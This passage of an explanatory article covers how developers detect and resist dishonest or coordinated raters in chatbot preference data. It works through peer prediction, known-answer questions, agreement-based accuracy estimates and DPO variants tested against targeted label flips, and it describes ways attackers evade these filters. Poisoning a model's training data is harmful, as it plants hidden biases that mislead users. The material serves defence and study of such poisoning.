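The guarantee is weak until many rounds have passed. For $N$ users and $T$ rounds, it limits the app's total extra error to $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. With 50 users, this allows an average extra error per round of up to 0.42 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. At one round a week, 100 rounds would take about two years. In the researchers' experiments, however, the method identified the most accurate user with a probability above 90%.

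### When the outcome matters more than the fee

Peer prediction and the truth serum assume that raters care only about their pay. Lehmann states this assumption and notes that advisers who care about the decision pose a different problem that needs different rules. These schemes may therefore give a lazy rater a reason to read the answers, but they offer little protection against a rater with an agenda.

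The peer-prediction payments above would do little to deter the small-company owner who cast 70 false votes. Hiding a problem costs a rater about six cents if the other reports are honest, so 70 such lies would cost about $4.40. The owner would lie if a flattering chatbot were worth more than that. To deter an owner who stood to gain $10,000, the developer would have to make each lie cost at least $143 by multiplying every payment by about 2,300. Honest raters would then earn nearly $2,000 for judging a single answer, unless the developer could charge raters for reports that scored badly.

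A large campaign could even give honest raters a financial reason to lie. Suppose a campaign submits 70 of the 170 reports on an answer, all falsely claiming that there is no problem. A rater who sees the problem and knows about the campaign has a 24% chance of being compared with someone who reports it. That rater would earn an average of 79 cents for an honest report and 81 cents for a false one. With these payments, lying earns more than honesty once false reports make up more than about 31% of the total.

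Hao and Duan's weights have a similar weakness, because their proof assumes that users want as much influence as possible for its own sake. A user might instead build up influence to use it once. With 50 users and 100 rounds, the recommended value of $\alpha$ is 0.19, so a user who tells one complete lie in a round with a single question loses 19% of their weight. With 10,000 rounds, the loss is less than 2%. A user who wanted to mislead the app about only one road could be honest about all the others and keep almost all their influence.

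## Can dishonest reports be detected and discounted?

Payment rules do little to deter someone who cares more about the outcome than the fee, so developers also need ways to find false reports after collecting them. They can filter reports by comparing each one with something they have more reason to trust, such as a known answer or other raters' reports.

### Questions with known answers

The simplest check is to hide questions with known answers among a rater's ordinary tasks. Suppose a rater must get at least 16 of 20 such questions right. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing, while a careful rater who is right 95% of the time will almost certainly pass. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of known-answer questions should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides.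 By that rule, 20 questions would suit a rater who makes 400 comparisons.

Such questions are hard to find for preference data, because reasonable raters often disagree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, used an existing reward model to pick the comparisons where it was most confident which answer was better. In the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident, the model matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on most of the six data sets they tried. They suggest that experts then review the selection. Without this review, honest raters would fail the check if they contradicted a false preference that the reward model had learned.

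Known-answer questions also have to look like the rest of the work. In an experiment with 90 online annotators, Liu and colleagues tested realistic questions against ones that told the annotator which answer to select. For each kind, they compared annotators who got every question right with those who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in the quality of their other work when the questions were realistic.

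Raters who know about the check may do just enough to pass it. Liu and colleagues model a company that pays a bonus to everyone who passes. If raters always worked equally hard, luck would quickly matter less as the company added questions. But raters who expect to pass comfortably can reduce their effort until they are close to the pass mark, where a few unlucky answers decide the result. With $n$ questions, the variance of the result falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. If the variance were 0.1 with 25 questions, it would be about 0.04 with 100, compared with 0.0001 at the exponential rate of an ordinary statistical test.

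Raters can also identify known-answer questions by comparing notes. Suppose a job contains 10,000 questions, 20 of which have known answers, and each rater gets 10 of those 20 and 90 ordinary questions, all chosen at random. Two raters will on average share five known-answer questions but fewer than one ordinary question, so a question they have both seen is probably a test. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) therefore advises against using only a few known-answer questions in a large batch.

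Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that lets raters share this kind of information. It worked even against several ways of randomising the questions or generating them automatically. Raters who used it spent more time on suspected test questions without neglecting the others, so the overall quality of their work rose.

Someone with an agenda can get past the test questions without identifying them. The small-company owner who cast 70 false votes could answer honestly about everything else. If 1% of the job concerns that company, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen test questions does. Asking the same question twice, which *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) lists as another common filter, would not expose the owner either, because it catches only inconsistent raters. The developer also has to pay for the same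 work twice.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If several people rate the same items, a developer can estimate how accurate each of them is without knowing any of the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for doing this with patient records, where different clinicians may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. For questions with two possible answers, it works as follows:

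1. Take the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate how often each rater is right, separately for questions where the answer seems to be yes and where it seems to be no.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The weighting can let one good rater overrule two poor ones. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two who are each right 60% of the time say no. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are

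$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4,$$

so yes has an 80% chance of being correct, although a simple majority vote would have chosen no.

A simplified version shows how agreement reveals accuracy. Assume that three raters, A, B and C, make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate whichever answer is correct. If A is right with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, they agree with probability $c_{AB} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, which means that

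$$2c_{AB} - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1).$$

Each pair of raters gives one such equation, and solving the three equations gives

$$(2a-1)^2 = \frac{(2c_{AB}-1)(2c_{AC}-1)}{2c_{BC}-1}.$$

If every pair agrees 68% of the time, each rater is right 80% of the time. The majority of the three is then right with probability $0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2$, or 89.6%.

The next table shows what happens if B secretly copies A. All three raters would still be right 80% of the time.

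| | Independent raters | B copies A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 68% | 100% |
| C agrees with A, and with B | 68% | 68% |
| Estimated accuracy of A and B | 80% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of C | 80% | 68% |
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 80% |

A and B now decide every case, because C can never outvote them. If they agree to lie about a subject, the majority will be wrong every time. The formula also gives the colluders a perfect score and the only independent rater the lowest one. Like peer prediction, the method depends on raters not coordinating their answers.

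It also depends on most raters being honest. Three raters who were each right only 20% of the time would also agree in 68% of cases, so agreement rates alone can't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes software that starts by assuming raters are right 60% of the time. This assumption has about as much weight as eight past answers in each category, so it steers the estimates towards treating raters as honest but can't protect against a large group of liars.

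When liars are in the minority, the method can make good use of them. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, score each rater by

$$S = (\alpha + \beta - 1)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of true yeses that the rater marks as yes and $\beta$ the share of true noes marked as no. Someone who clicks at random scores 0. An honest rater who is right 90% of the time scores 0.64, and so does a liar who is wrong 90% of the time, because the developer can simply reverse the liar's answers. This fails if the lies concern only one subject, because Raykar and Yu's basic model gives each rater the same accuracy on every item.

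### When most of the data may be false

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what a developer can still learn if only a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is genuine. The rest can be anything, including data an attacker chose in order to hide the truth.

Suppose 1,000 people report the rent for a typical flat in a town. The 300 honest reports are close to €900, but 350 false ones are close to €600 and another 350 close to €1,300. Nobody could tell from the reports alone which group was honest. The developer could still narrow the answer to three candidates, and a few rents verified from signed leases would show which was right. An attacker could avoid standing out by reporting €910, but that would do little harm.

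Charikar and colleagues proved that this approach works for many kinds of estimation. Their algorithm produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. They expect the number of verified examples needed to choose among $m$ candidates to grow only with the logarithm of $m$. For estimating an average, the error of the best candidate is at most roughly proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the genuine data vary and $\alpha$ is the genuine share of the data. If that share falls from 40% to 10%, this limit roughly doubles.

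*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends the idea to labels from crowds of online workers, for rules that label a case yes above some cutoff and no below it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) studies how to make the candidates more accurate, because earlier algorithms produced only rough ones, which left the final answer rough however well the developer chose among them.

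This approach works less well for preference comparisons than for rents. A single vote can't be an outlier, because it has only two possible values, and a false vote looks the same as an honest vote from someone in the minority. The developer would have to look for unusual patterns across many votes. The verified examples must also represent the honest data. A hundred verified comparisons about cooking would not help the developer decide which votes about a company's safety record to believe.

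### Training that tolerates false votes

Some training methods try to limit the damage from false votes without identifying them. One of them runs the earlier formula for random errors backwards. A developer who knows the fraction $e$ of reversed choices can recover an answer's true share $p$ from its recorded share $p'$:

$$p = \frac{p' - e}{1-2e}.$$

If 30% of choices are reversed at random, correcting for the errors restores a recorded share of 62% to the original 80%. But if the false votes are deliberate, the same correction can increase their effect. After the owner's 70 false votes, the accurate answer had 80 votes out of 170, or 47%. A developer who assumed a random error rate of 30% would adjust this to 43%, widening the false answer's lead.

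In October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared several such methods using 160,000 preference comparisons derived from Reddit. They reversed 48,000 of them (30%), which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each model's choices among 100 candidate answers diverged from those of a model trained normally on the clean data. Lower scores are better, and zero means no difference.

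| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Flips aimed at a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correct for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Give surprising comparisons less weight | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Give surprising comparisons more weight | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Remove high-impact comparisons | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
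| Add a penalty for moving away from the starting model | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Remove high-impact comparisons and add the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction for random flips was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones. Giving less weight to comparisons that the model currently gets wrong also backfired, because a model that has begun to learn from false votes gets the honest ones wrong.

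Yang and colleagues' own method removes the comparisons that would affect training most if flipped. The developer can calculate this effect before training, without knowing which comparisons are false. The method worked very well when the attacker had flipped exactly those comparisons. In the targeted attack, however, it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, and the result was slightly worse than with ordinary DPO. Adding the penalty lowered the score to 0.118, but most of the improvement came from the penalty, which alone lowered it to 0.130.

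These defences can do harm when there is no attack. The "no flips" column assumes that the developer knows the data are clean and so removes nothing. A developer who wrongly expected 30% of the comparisons to be false and removed that share would get a score of 0.018. Giving those comparisons less weight instead of deleting them would reduce the score to 0.007. The penalty does much more harm, moving the model further from the desired result (0.069) than random flips do under ordinary DPO (0.041). In further tests with fewer flipped comparisons, the defences could do more harm than the attack. This matters because the 70 false votes in the small-company example were only 0.7% of the data.

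The tests also used a simple model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Yang and colleagues' guarantees apply only to models of this kind, and only if the developer doesn't underestimate the number of flips.

### Judging users by their choices between two models

Known-answer questions don't work for ordinary chatbot users, because users write their own prompts. The method in *Users as Annotators* instead shows the user answers from two different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones should choose each about equally often. If attentive users prefer the stronger model with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ prefers it with probability

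$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is 0 for someone who clicks at random and 1 for someone who is fully attentive.

Suppose $\mu$ is 74%, as it was for one pair of models in the study. A developer who kept only users who chose the stronger model in at least 31 of 50 comparisons would wrongly reject about 2% of fully attentive users and keep 6% of random clickers. With ten comparisons and a cutoff of seven, those figures would rise to 25% and 17%. The method therefore needs a fairly long record for each user.

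The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, using a reward model to simulate an attentive person's choices. After they removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive, the trained model's win rate against the untrained one rose by one to six percentage points. Removing users didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because there was no stronger model to prefer. A very large difference between the models can also make the comparisons less useful for training.

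The formula describes careless users, not attentive users who lie about one subject. It can also make an honest user look careless. If a lawyer asks specialised questions on which the stronger model gives the better answer only 55% of the time, the formula puts the lawyer's attentiveness at about 0.2 when $\mu$ is 74%. The study notes that users' prompts may differ in this way and suggests grouping similar users or accounting for the prompts.

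### Honest minorities and experts

The main objection to these filters is that people can disagree with the majority for good reasons, as in the lawyer's case. Suppose A and B are general practitioners who overlook the same errors in a chatbot's medical answers, and C is a specialist who notices them. Their agreement rates might match those in the table where B copied A. C would then get the lowest accuracy estimate because C knows more than the others.

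Removing people who disagree also makes the remaining reports look more unanimous than they should. If a filter removes half the minority from an honest 80-to-20 vote, the fitted gap between the scores grows from 1.39 points to 2.08. The chatbot would then give even less weight to people such as the pupils who needed to hear about Pell Grants. X runs the same risk by removing Community Notes raters who often disagree with the final outcome.

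Known-answer questions are less likely to count against honest raters who hold minority views if the developer uses only questions whose answers nearly everyone agrees on. But those questions tend to be easy, so the developer can't use them to tell an expert from an ordinary careful rater.

A better response to disagreement is to investigate it. In the example where B copied A, C disagrees with the other two in 32% of cases. According to the estimates, A and B are right in all of these, but C is right in half of them. If an expert checked five of these cases at random, they would have a 97% chance of finding at least one in which C was right. The developer would then know that the estimates were wrong, without checking thousands of comparisons. The expert should also check some cases where everyone agrees, because all three raters are wrong in 4% of cases in this example.

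An audit is only as reliable as the auditor. The Soviet farm worker, for example, was punished for making a true accusation. Checking the content of each training example may not be enough either. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Audits are also less useful for questions of taste, where there is no fact to check. Asking raters for their reasons can help, since an auditor can check a factual one, such as that an answer left out a warning. If the disagreement is purely about taste, the developer can try to serve several groups instead of deciding which is right. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) proposes a version of DPO that gives more weight to whichever group of users the model currently serves worst, within a limit the developer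 sets. This could protect an honest minority from being outvoted. But if one of the groups were a coordinated campaign, its false votes would get extra weight in the same way. The method also doesn't distinguish noisy feedback from real differences of opinion within a group, so the developer would need other evidence to tell an honest minority from a campaign.
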